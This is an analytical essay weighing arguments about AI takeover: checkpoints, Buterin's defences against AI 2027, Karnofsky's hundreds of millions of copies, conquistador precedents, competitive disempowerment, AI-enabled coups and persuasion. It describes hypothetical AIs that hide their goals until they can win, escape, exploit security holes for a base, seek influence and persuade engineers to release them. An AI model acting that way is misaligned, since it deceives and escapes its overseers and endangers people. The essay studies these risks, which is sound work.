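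In later slides for the World Bank, Narayanan predicts that generative AI will become part of most knowledge work, and that most human tasks will consist of specifying what AIs should do and controlling them. He compares this to the internet, which took a few decades to become part of most knowledge work. It decimated some professions but had only small effects on productivity.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI's effects may be gradual at first but may not stay gradual, and that controlling it may require technical breakthroughs. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, asks what people will do if AI takes over most decisions, including those of a chief executive like Apple's Tim Cook. When machines took over physical work, people could move to mental work, but it is harder to see what they would do if AI took over that too.

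Narayanan answers that people will supervise AI systems. Supervision can keep us safe only if people understand the systems and are willing to overrule them when this costs money. Narayanan and Kapoor present "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. The prescription may be sensible, but we can't count on people to follow it.

### Checkpoints

Some critics explicitly assume that people would notice the danger and intervene. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument and quote a short version from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is not to build one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn it off. By 2023 he was warning that AI posed an existential risk, though he was worried about malicious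 people rather than superintelligence.

Blake Richards and co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would at first depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so it would have reason to preserve us, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. In their view, it could do without us only after we had automated the whole economy, and we could stop at many points before then. They added that we could refuse to give it control of weapons.

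Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after someone has built a superintelligence are nearly useless, because it could make money on the financial markets, manipulate public opinion and use hacking to get weapons that nobody had given it. Like Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, they expect that hidden copies of the AI and people's dependence on it would prevent a shutdown.

This is a good reply to anyone who grants a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, since his definition includes planning and persuasion, but it won't convince someone who doubts that intelligence can bring such abilities. In financial markets, for instance, an AI would face many competitors, who may have excellent AIs of their own.

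The remaining option is not to build a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues find this more promising, but point out that developers would have to recognise a dangerous AI in advance and then cooperate to prevent it. New abilities have surprised developers before, and methods for explaining how an AI works can produce convincing but false explanations. Companies also have a financial reason to play down the risk. An open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, but no leading laboratory joined it.

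Those difficulties are human failures that don't require the AI to have unusual powers, so the checkpoints argument moves the dispute from the AI's abilities to ours. Having several checkpoints helps only if they can fail separately. If five independent checkpoints each had an even chance of stopping a disaster, all five would fail only about 3 per cent of the time. But if companies ignore one warning for fear of losing to a competitor, they will probably ignore the next one for the same reason.

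### Defenders who stand still

People could be alert and still lose if they had nothing to fight with. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the unhappy ending of *AI 2027* depends on people being this defenceless. In that scenario, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, an AI called Consensus-1 infects almost everyone with quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030. It then triggers the weapons with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

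Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the attacker gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, although *AI 2027* predicts cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. He suggests that better air filtering and ventilation might cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, immediate detection of infections by a factor of three, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, so a disease that each carrier would otherwise pass to 15 people would reach fewer than one on average and die out. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install air filters by then.

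Even imperfect defences might deter an AI that already held a lot of power, because it might not want to risk that power on a biological attack that could partly fail. Buterin doesn't claim that such defences would make a biological war safe.

Buterin applies the same reasoning to hacking. An AI that is very good at finding bugs gives attackers an advantage while only they have it, but once developers have one too, they can fix the bugs before releasing their software. He says that if millions of superintelligent AIs still couldn't secure the systems that keep people alive, we should reconsider how powerful superintelligence is. To defend against persuasion, he wants each person to have their own loyal AI that is only slightly less capable than the persuader.

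Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that in the scenario's unhappy ending nobody has learned to make an AI loyal to anyone. Abram Demski adds in the same discussion that the defensive technology would come from AIs allied with the attacker, which could build it badly or not at all. Tom Davidson suggests asking human experts for their fifty best ideas and checking whether the AI had left out any good ones. Kokotajlo doubts that this would work, because employees wouldn't agree on whether an omission was sabotage or a difference of opinion.

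They also disagree about how large a lead the attacker needs. Kokotajlo fears that loyal AIs six months behind would lose. Davidson thinks six months would matter little, since it would take years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. Buterin said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that the answer depends on how AI improves. If two AIs double in ability every year and one is six months ahead, it will always be about 1.4 times as capable. But suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. After 22 and a half months the leader will have doubled four times and its rival not quite twice, so the leader will be more than four times as capable and still pulling ahead.

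Buterin's defences also depend on what people do beforehand. Local authorities would need to control their own physical security, computer systems would have to withstand the first attack, and people would have to want to defend themselves. Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, responded to such hopes in general by asking why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Buterin accepts that some of his countermeasures may be unrealistic on a short timeline, and he supports slowing the development of superintelligent AI to give people more time to prepare.

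## The case that many human-level AIs would be enough

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about how far one AI must pull ahead of the others before it could win. Holden Karnofsky thinks AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than us, as long as there are enough AIs. In his 2022 essay, he summarizes the cognitive superpowers Bostrom describes, then says the danger doesn't depend on them. He thinks AIs that outnumbered us and had more resources could win by force, without subtle manipulation.

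Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as large as ours and growing quickly, who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. We would worry about them even if none was a genius and none could set foot on Earth. He thinks we should worry about a large population of AIs for the same reason.

### Three hundred million copies

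Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the human brain. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of computer arithmetic. He assumes that developers train the first human-level AI in about 2036 with 10^30 FLOP, and that one copy needs 10^14 FLOP per second to run. If the developer then spends as much computing on running copies as it spent on training, it gets

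10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds of work.

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million copies running for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run AIs more cheaply, which might bring their number into the billions.

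The number of copies depends on the ratio of training compute to the compute needed to run each copy, so an AI that took less compute to train would start with fewer copies. If training took only 10^27 FLOP and running a copy still took 10^14 FLOP per second, the developer could run about 300,000 copies for a year. Karnofsky says that Cotra's central estimates would give more copies than his own figures, but they also imply a later date.

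One reader asked what would happen if the developer spent nearly all its money on training and had none left to run copies. Karnofsky replied that if investors had paid for a speculative project, they would probably pay as much again once it had worked. That is plausible, but his scenario needs computing to become much cheaper by 2036, since 10^30 FLOP would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's annual output.

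Some of these inputs look different in 2026. Karnofsky pictured a single finished system, but companies already run large numbers of less capable ones. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. Karnofsky's figure is ten thousand times larger, but the 30,000 excludes other companies and Anthropic's customers, so the total must be much higher. These agents are not yet substitutes for skilled people, however. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

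Computing power is also scarcer than Karnofsky's calculation implies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises an estimate from May 2026 that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing to meet it. OpenAI likewise describes computing as a limit on its research that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. To run hundreds of millions of copies of a newly trained AI, the developer would therefore have to turn away customers or delay other projects, which it would presumably do if the copies were worth more. There is also plenty of computing to buy or rent elsewhere, since Epoch AI finds that the leading laboratories don't yet use most of the world's AI computing.

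### Copies that want the same thing

A large population of AIs is dangerous in Karnofsky's sense only if its members side with one another against people. He doesn't argue in the essay that they would. He asks readers to suppose that, for some strange reason, humans keep designing AIs that work together to overthrow them, and then considers who would win.

A reader asked him why we should expect AIs to coordinate with each other. He said it was unclear whether they would share many goals or find it easier to work with each other than with humans, but he thought each was reasonably likely if developers built all the AIs in very similar ways. One critic who worked through his 2036 scenario in detail adds that copies of the same model would understand one another well, and that companies would train them to work in teams. But companies would also adapt the copies to different jobs, and copies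 that kept learning after release might become less alike.

Even identical copies may not share a goal. Two equally greedy twins both want money, but each wants it for himself. A million copies of an AI that wanted high marks for its own work might compete for those marks, whereas a million copies that wanted there to be more paperclips would have strong reason to cooperate. The large number of AIs Karnofsky describes would help them only if they shared a goal in this second sense.

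This matters for his answer to people who expect a balance of power, in which many companies and governments use AIs to keep each other in check. He replies that the outcome depends on how the total strength of AIs compares with that of humans. That is true if the AIs are all on one side. If they are divided, some will defend us, and adding more AIs needn't make our position worse.

Even if the copies shared a goal, they would still have to organise. A manager at a trading firm who received a million new employees would need job descriptions and several layers of management before getting much out of them. People already struggle to keep up with far fewer AIs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. But AIs conspiring against people wouldn't wait for human reviewers, and they could manage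 one another.

Human-level AIs might also avoid problems that take human organisations a great deal of effort. A commenter on *How dangerous is human-level AI?* points out that building an army involves much more than teaching people to shoot, because commanders also have to stop soldiers from stealing supplies, joining the enemy or overthrowing them. An army of completely loyal copies would have none of these problems. AI agents already acted together in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but attacking one company takes much less coordination than fighting a war.

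### Somewhere safe to run

People could still switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, so he supposes they could get what he calls a headquarters, property where they can run computers and build equipment without interference. They might get human allies to rent it for them. They might exploit security holes in a company's servers and appear to work for the company while pursuing their own plans. Or they might already be operating enough military drones to defend a piece of territory.

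From there, the AIs could make money, buy more computers, develop weapons and have factories build robots they could later control. Like Bostrom's AI, most of them would behave well until they had a good chance of winning. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but says that civil wars have those too and still start suddenly. A reader objected that humans can also start fighting quickly, and that they would have more reason to unite than in a civil war because an AI takeover would be bad for nearly everyone.

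The critic of the 2036 scenario thinks governments might supply the headquarters without the AIs having to persuade anyone. If the United States and China were racing to build human-level AI, each would want to protect its research from spies and missiles. They might put the AIs in fortified sites with their own power supplies, staffed by isolated people who cared more about beating the other country than about risks to humanity.

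It is less clear that the AIs could turn a safe site into overwhelming force. They would need time and materials to test and manufacture any drug or drone they designed, and the first company with human-level AI might have a lead of only six months to two years. Nor could 300 million AIs all get rich by trading on the same financial markets. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* argues that a human-level AI would find it hard to earn more than average, because many similar systems would already have taken the new opportunities.

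The same essay points out that a human-level AI that killed everyone wouldn't last long unless it had first worked out how to keep the power on and replace broken hard drives. This is a serious problem for an AI acting alone. A large population of AIs could divide up the work, but it would need robots and factories as well as software, and people would have more time to notice what it was doing.

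A commenter there suggests treating world conquest as a thousand obstacles, each with a 1 per cent chance of stopping the attempt. A single AI would then succeed about once in 23,000 tries. The commenter adds that if someone built a thousand such AIs, maybe one would succeed, but on these figures the chance of any succeeding would be only about 4 per cent. With 30,000 independent attempts, it would be over 70 per cent. But the attempts wouldn't be independent, because people would learn from the first few thousand failures, so having many AIs helps them far more if they can cooperate than if they try one at a time.

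### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Karnofsky's argument assumes that the AIs are roughly as numerous as people. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that much smaller forces have conquered large parts of the world with only modest advantages.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, hoping to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. He entered the capital as a guest and took the emperor hostage. The inhabitants later drove him out, killing many of his men, and he took shelter with the Tlaxcalans, who were already thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs. When he attacked the capital again in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. He won, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with their local allies and ruled them too.

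Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532. He said he came in peace, ambushed the emperor at their meeting, and gave orders to the Incas through him for months before murdering him. The Spanish then ruled through puppets, though they took another four decades to finish the conquest.

Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand soldiers. In 1506 he helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean, and by 1513 he had largely done it, sometimes against enemies with more cannons than he had.

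Kokotajlo infers that a small force can sometimes win with a tiny share of the world's resources, little knowledge of the place it is invading, and only slightly better technology and cunning than its opponents. The conquerors weren't even united, since Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have conquered Mexico, so he gives much of the credit to strategy and diplomacy, which the Spanish and Portuguese had practised elsewhere. He suggests that an AI might get the same benefit from a modest advantage in intelligence.

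Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the Mechanize essay, objected that smallpox was the main cause of the Incas' defeat. By some estimates it killed 60 to 90 per cent of them within a few years, including the previous emperor and his heir, whose deaths led to the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Europeans had technological advantages over many African societies too, but didn't conquer most of them until the late nineteenth century. Barnett attributes this to Africans' existing immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas.

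In reply, Kokotajlo pointed out that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that Cortés had seized the emperor and found important allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs. He also argued that an empire ten thousand times stronger than its invaders would still be a thousand times stronger after losing 90 per cent of its people, so its defeat would still need explaining. Barnett answered that a society that loses nine people in ten keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command collapses. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew this concession after reading three history books.

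Afonso's campaign is good evidence against the disease explanation, but he captured ports rather than empires. The conquerors' advantages are also hard to call small. Steel weapons, cavalry and disciplined formations were old in Europe but new to the Aztecs and Incas, and one military historian puts the indigenous Americans thousands of years behind in military technology. Portuguese warships were almost unbeatable in the Indian Ocean. The three cases are therefore better evidence that conquerors needn't be geniuses than that a slight advantage is enough.

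A leading AI project might be able to turn a short lead into a large one. Kokotajlo (2019) guesses in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that Germany in 1939 could have beaten the world of 1910 about nine times out of ten. If AI makes progress ten to a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, thirty years of progress would take between three years and about four months. A project could get that far ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined, because it could use everyone's published discoveries while keeping its own discoveries secret.

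Kokotajlo gives this at least a 30 per cent chance of putting a single project in a position to take over. Keeping the secret is the hard part. He imagines spies and leaks cutting the lead to six months, which at those speeds would be equal to only five to fifty years of progress at the earlier pace. That lead would reach his thirty-year threshold only if progress were at least sixty times faster than before.

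### Allies and divisions

In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had at least eighty local warriors for every Spaniard. This makes Mexico poor evidence that invaders can win without human weakness. The Tlaxcalans reasonably resented the Aztecs and may have been right that Cortés could help defeat them, but they trusted him to keep his word afterwards. The emperors who let armed strangers come so close were also too trusting. Kokotajlo describes a similar scenario in which people with AI advisers defeat other people and the advisers gradually become the real rulers.

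Defenders who knew more about the threat have fared better. The Dutch warned the Japanese government before an American fleet arrived in the 1850s to force Japan to open to trade, and Japan's leader stayed well away from the Americans. Japan kept its independence and modernised. Kokotajlo suggested this comparison himself, though he thought Japan's unity might have mattered more than its knowledge.

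Karnofsky's argument depends less on allies, because his AIs have other ways to get a headquarters. But exploiting security holes also relies on human carelessness, and drones help the AIs only if people have put AIs in charge of weapons. People could do that without being careless if the AIs had behaved perfectly for years and passed every safety test.

Running only a few human-level AIs wouldn't remove the danger either, because that would leave a great deal of computing power for an escaped one to rent. It could start with a handful of copies and a few human allies, and look like an ordinary trading firm to outsiders. But it would first have to escape, and competent people would have tried hard to prevent that.

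To beat competent people, Karnofsky's AIs would therefore have to share a goal, hide it from everyone looking for it, and already have an important role in the economy or the armed forces. None of this requires an AI cleverer than a skilled person, so he gives a good reason to drop superintelligence from the premises. He gives less reason to drop human weakness, because people would have to be rather careless to put hundreds of millions of AIs to work without being able to tell whether they were loyal.

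## The case that careless and divided humans are enough

The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario could defeat humanity only if people deployed them rather carelessly. Supporters of the human-weakness reading reply that people are careless, so they expect AI to be able to defeat us long before it could defeat people who were as careful as possible.

### Weaknesses before strengths

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, said in *Humane*, a 2019 talk to people from the technology industry, that everybody was waiting for technology to surpass human strengths and had missed "this much earlier moment when technology actually overwhelms human weaknesses". He made the point again that June at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing *Optimizing for Engagement* (2019). He says in his statement to the committee that he learned it as a child magician. A magician can fool an astrophysicist without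 knowing astrophysics, but needs to know the astrophysicist's weaknesses.

His main example is YouTube, whose recommendation system uses people's clicks to predict which video will keep them watching longest. According to Harris, in about 2017 roughly 20 per cent of Google's search results on the flat Earth supported the theory, compared with 90 per cent of YouTube's recommendations. Nobody at YouTube was trying to convince people that the Earth is flat, and the system only had to be very good at finding what people would watch.

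Harris is right that an attacker can ignore a defender's strengths if the weaknesses are enough. But he was talking about social media, and losing two hours to videos is far less serious than losing control of a country. By his own account, YouTube also fixed the flat-Earth problem. For an attack to succeed, the weakness must also give access to what the attacker wants. Tricking a clerk into paying a forged invoice can lose a company's money, but it doesn't give the attacker control of an army.

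Harris also worries that technology is making people worse at solving problems such as climate change, by shortening their attention spans and spreading conspiracy theories. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen similarly argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that existing AI could make other existential risks worse, for instance by degrading the information people rely on or shifting power between states, companies and citizens. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war this century would be 10 per cent without AI, and AI-generated propaganda raises it to 12 per cent. AI would then be responsible for a sixth of the risk without having any goals of its own. This argument doesn't need superintelligence, but we can learn little from it about whether AI could take over, because the deaths in this example would be caused by nuclear weapons.

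### Disasters that a competent society would stop

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* applies the same idea to AI takeover. It imagines people who respond badly to new threats, whereas most takeover stories assume competent defenders. The AIs in its scenarios can do original science but can't rapidly improve themselves or gain a decisive strategic advantage.

In its main example, AIs of this kind work with human sympathisers to develop a supervirus. The research is slow and takes many experiments. The AIs don't need to hide because nobody competent is looking, and some of the research even appears on public blogs and forums. The people who worry about the project have no power to stop it, while those who do are busy, are helping, or have listened to someone who profits from it and says there is nothing to fear.

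The essay presents several other failures as realistic. A minister might ring an AI company and tell it to turn off a safety filter that is hurting the country's industry. A company might refuse to use an alignment technique because it would add 2 per cent to costs. Officials might dismiss early warnings, perhaps even deaths, as alarmism or a public relations problem. Secrets might leak to groups that don't care about safety. Companies might also keep relying on scalable oversight (methods that let people judge AI work they couldn't check unaided) after the AIs had become too capable for it.

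The essay also predicts that a misaligned AI would find many willing helpers. Some people would think the AI's goals were better than humanity's, and others would find the project exciting or profitable. Even if only one adult in a million felt this way, that would be several thousand people. Bostrom's AI needs a superpower in social manipulation to recruit supporters, but an AI with volunteers could recruit them by ordinary means such as email.

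The essay's evidence of incompetence is a list of blunders at technology companies, including Summer Yue's struggle to stop an AI assistant from deleting her email. These blunders show that experts can be careless when little is at stake. They don't show that governments would ignore a supervirus, since people who are careless about small risks may still act in an emergency. The attack on Hugging Face is a more serious test than the deleted email, but it is still much less alarming than a plague.

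The contrast with earlier scenarios is also less sharp than the essay suggests. One reply notes that Kokotajlo doesn't think *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, depicts a competent American government. Another accepts that many scenarios already assume incompetence, "just not enough of it". A third suggests that much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from different views of how competent people are. Optimists often say that some method could make AI safe, and pessimists may agree but doubt that the people in charge will use it properly.

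### How competition takes decisions away from people

The supervirus story requires people to ignore an obvious danger. In slower disaster stories, everyone can see what is happening and acts fairly sensibly, but the outcome is still one nobody wanted.

Suppose two shipping companies each earn $10 million a year with human managers. If only one lets AI make its decisions, it earns $14 million and its rival earns $4 million. If both do, they cut their prices and each earns $7 million. Whatever its rival does, each company earns more by automating: $14 million instead of $10 million if the rival keeps its human managers, and $7 million instead of $4 million if it doesn't. Both therefore automate, and both earn less than before. They could agree not to, but the agreement would also have to bind every foreign competitor. Harris described the same problem in Axios' *Former Googler outlines how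 Big Tech can stop "downgrading humanity"* (2019), saying that the first company to behave ethically would lose to those that didn't.

Andrew Critch traces this process to human extinction in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his scenario, companies first buy software that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers then find that it can also direct their staff and even settle quarrels. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated companies trade with each other in materials, construction and manufacturing, until together they can make everything they need. They replace almost all their workers and give them generous payoffs.

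Then people lose the ability to check what the companies are doing. Human-run banks are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need for an audit. Even the directors can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. It is hard to sue, because the legal test is harm to consumers, and consumers are getting excellent goods at very low prices. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for necessities, and the companies' facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies then use up the farmland, the drinking water and eventually the oxygen.

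In another version, the banks keep up by automating, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract more companies and grow faster, so strict countries relax their rules or cease to matter. By then a shutdown would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them. Critch compares the process to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the wanderer catches up. Similarly, making one company behave better might change very little. He therefore wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as build AIs that strongly prefer not to push humans aside.

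Competition explains well why people would hand over decisions, but not why they would suffocate. The companies' shareholders need oxygen too, so AIs that did what the shareholders wanted would preserve enough for them. Critch's answer is that training has given the companies' AIs opaque objectives that happened to produce good business results, so the companies don't really have the goals their owners intended. His story therefore depends on misaligned AI as well as competition. It also depends on the AIs being able to hold off the world's governments by the end, though they could be numerous and well equipped, like Karnofsky's, without being superintelligent.

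### Getting what we can measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) explains how AI could end up with such goals even if people were trying to supervise it. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. An AI can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many arguments and seeing which ones work. It can't use the same method to help Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because no quick test shows whether he chose well. Similarly, it is easier to reduce the number of crimes people report than the number they commit.

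As AI gets better at trial and error, society increasingly pursues the goals it can measure over those it can't. A police force that wants fewer complaints might solve more crimes at first, but eventually finds it easier to hide its failures and intimidate people who complain. For a while, we notice such problems and choose better measures. But society becomes too complicated for us to do this unaided, so we use AI to correct the problems, and we have to judge its corrections by measurable results too. Investors still own profitable companies on paper, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world. Many people suspect something is wrong, but they can't agree on what, and countries that slow down fall behind.

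In this story, the AI fools people even if nobody designed it to, because manipulation is one of the behaviors that trial and error produces.

Christiano adds a more violent ending. Some AIs might come to seek influence for its own sake. They would do well in training, because good performance is a way to get influence, and they would stay useful for as long as that helped them gain it. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might make many automated systems fail together. If people could no longer recover from such a failure, the influence-seeking AIs would have little reason to keep cooperating. Even without an obvious disaster, generals might one day give an order and find that their automated army ignores it.

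One commenter objects that the most influential AIs would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should try to prevent it. Every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, but we don't worry much about that. Another commenter replies that many Chinese commanders became warlords around the same time without a strong agreement to act together. That is a fair precedent, but each commander could seize a province, while an AI would need some reason to expect a share of what was left after a catastrophe.

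Christiano doesn't present his story as a case of human carelessness. In the comments, he says that he wanted to show what failure would look like if people were not "asleep at the wheel," and that the danger would be worse if they were. He imagines people who try to make AI safe but don't try well enough, though he thinks people who try will most likely succeed.

The AIs in Christiano's scenario are also more than modestly capable, since by the end human reasoning can't compete with theirs. He expects AI to become catastrophic only shortly before the singularity, a period of extremely rapid progress driven by AI. He also agrees that a robot takeover would follow soon after people lost control, perhaps within about a year. But he argues that the last chance to prevent the disaster comes before the takeover, when life may still look prosperous. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*,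 he says the likeliest danger is a world in which very few humans understand the most important fields. People as careful as we are could still have that weakness.

### When the powerful no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues go further than Critch and Christiano and argue that people could lose control without any AI seizing it, because much of their influence over society comes from being needed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises how this could happen in three areas. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then decision-makers. In culture, a flood of AI-generated material changes which ideas spread, and may exploit human vulnerabilities. In politics, AI runs an efficient state in which citizens have no real part.

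The process could begin before AI can replace anyone completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If the assistants subtly change the values their teams act on, and the teams still outperform everyone else, then a growing share of important work will reflect values that people working alone wouldn't have chosen.

Reliance on AI may also become harder to reverse. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that companies that replace workers with AI save money now but lose the skills that keep complicated systems running. If a company stops hiring junior programmers, for instance, it will eventually run out of senior ones, and nobody will be left to check the AI's work. People may not notice the loss in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed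 forces could give up control in steps so small that nobody notices until it is gone.

Governments respond to citizens partly because they need people to work and pay taxes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future in which governments depend on taxes from AI to oil states such as Venezuela and Saudi Arabia, where it says rulers have little incentive to look after their people. Its claim that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty is plainly untrue of Saudi Arabia. Norway is also rich in oil but is still a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil. The comparison therefore suggests that good institutions can survive if people set them up before the money arrives, which is roughly what the paper recommends.

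Governments and anyone trying to seize power today also need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider what could happen if AIs replaced them. AI soldiers and officials might be loyal to whoever controls them. A company executive could also give AIs a secret loyalty before governments and armies start using them, or keep the most powerful systems for a small group.

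The AIs in a coup like this might do exactly what their master wants, so aligning them more closely with their master's wishes wouldn't help. The coup could succeed even if citizens weren't gullible or careless, because institutions rely on the possibility that enough people will refuse an illegal order and have no substitute if AIs replace those people. A government could prepare by requiring military AIs to obey the law and letting several independent bodies inspect them. If it did nothing, AI near human level might be enough for a coup, because tasks such as guarding a parliament don't require exceptional intelligence.

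Whether such a coup would be an existential catastrophe depends on how long it lasted. Most dictatorships eventually fall, usually because the dictator dies or the army changes sides. An AI army might never change sides, and it could serve the dictator's chosen successor just as loyally.

### Who would be left

The main objection to the human-weakness reading, raised in a reply to *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, is that AI is much less likely to kill everyone if it can't rapidly improve itself. AI research depends on many things working, such as chip factories and laboratories, so a wide range of disasters would stop it but leave some people alive.

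The reply describes a scenario in which AIs are good at hacking but poor at writing secure software. Scams and viruses fill the internet, hidden flaws in AI software let thieves steal computing power, and nobody knows which chips are safe. People go back to paper and ink, and companies mostly stop making chips. The reply compares this to Kessler syndrome, in which satellite collisions create debris that causes more collisions. Technology companies would suffer badly and the AIs might not survive, but humanity would.

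*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues, in more general terms, that describing a terrible disaster isn't enough to show that AI could cause extinction. Because people live in many different places and conditions, the argument must also explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

The supervirus story doesn't explain how the AIs would kill everyone and keep themselves running. Even a careless government would probably become more careful after the first million deaths, and a virus that killed 99 per cent of people would leave about 80 million. The AIs couldn't kill the survivors without first learning to run their own power stations and chip factories. Unless they could plan for this, which would make them more formidable than the essay suggests, they would probably break the machinery they depended on. Human incompetence would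 make the initial attack much easier, but it would do less to help the AIs survive the aftermath.

One commenter hopes that a severe near miss would make organisations more careful, and the essay's reply expresses the same hope. But people can't rely on getting such a warning. Christiano points out that if we deal well with small failures, we may see no medium-sized ones before a failure we can't recover from.

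The objection is much weaker against gradual loss of control, which needn't involve a disaster. People could be alive, rich and permanently unable to decide their own future. But anyone making this argument has to explain why the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki say that handing decisions to AI isn't enough to make it permanent, because people may still be able to replace the systems or change the rules. A society that took thirty years to automate itself could perhaps take another thirty to retrain its workers, even if that was expensive.

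For humans to lose control permanently, something would have to stop them from taking it back. Misaligned AIs could do that if they were powerful enough to defeat the people trying. A dictator with a loyal AI army could too. Without either, the obstacle would be competition between countries, since the first to give up its AIs would fall behind the rest. That is a human weakness, and it could plausibly last for decades. But competition alone would make the loss permanent only if it lasted forever, and AI would probably not stay near human level in the meantime.

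## How easily AI persuades or deceives people

Many AI takeover scenarios need a guard to open a door, a minister to ignore a warning or an engineer to approve bad code. Superpersuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or actions far more effectively than the most persuasive humans can, would make these easier to arrange. Careless companies, however, can hand decisions to AI without any AI persuading them to. People disagree about whether AI will become superpersuasive and whether a takeover would require it.

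### One engineer or two

How persuasive an AI must be depends on whom it has to persuade. Suppose it can get one person in 500 to break the rules, and any one of a company's 1,000 engineers could let it out. If the engineers decide independently, the AI has about an 86 per cent chance of persuading at least one. If it instead needs two particular engineers to agree, the same AI's chance falls to one in 250,000.

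The first case is also riskier for the AI than it looks, because it would probably have to approach hundreds of engineers who refused, and any of them could report it. An AI that could persuade one person in three would rarely need to approach so many. Modest persuasive power may therefore be enough against an organisation that trusts every employee and ignores complaints, while a well-run organisation might be safe from anything short of superpersuasion.

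### Dictators as proof

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online forum essay, argues that an AI wouldn't have to be much more persuasive than people already are. The author's friend had objected that society would resist, because people notice strange events and push back, whereas a computer can be fine one minute and hacked the next. The author answered that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon all took over countries, so an AI could pick an ambitious human and help them do the same. The AI could also back many people at once and give more help to those who made progress.

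Dictators face some political limits, but Stalin still got the atomic bomb. The essay infers that a dictator working for an AI could order people to build whatever the AI needed to stop depending on humans. It also considers the objection that dictators gain power mostly through luck. Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his chance, but an AI could also wait years, and mass unemployment caused by AI might provide the crisis it needed.

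The dictators show that one person can gain control of a country, but they did it without persuading most of the inhabitants. The Nazis never won more than 37 per cent of the vote in a free national election, and Hitler became chancellor because conservative politicians thought they could manage him. The Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote in 1917 and then closed the elected assembly by force. This partly supports the essay's argument, since an AI wouldn't need to persuade most people either. But it would need some of the other things these men had, such as a party, armed supporters and allies who expected to benefit.

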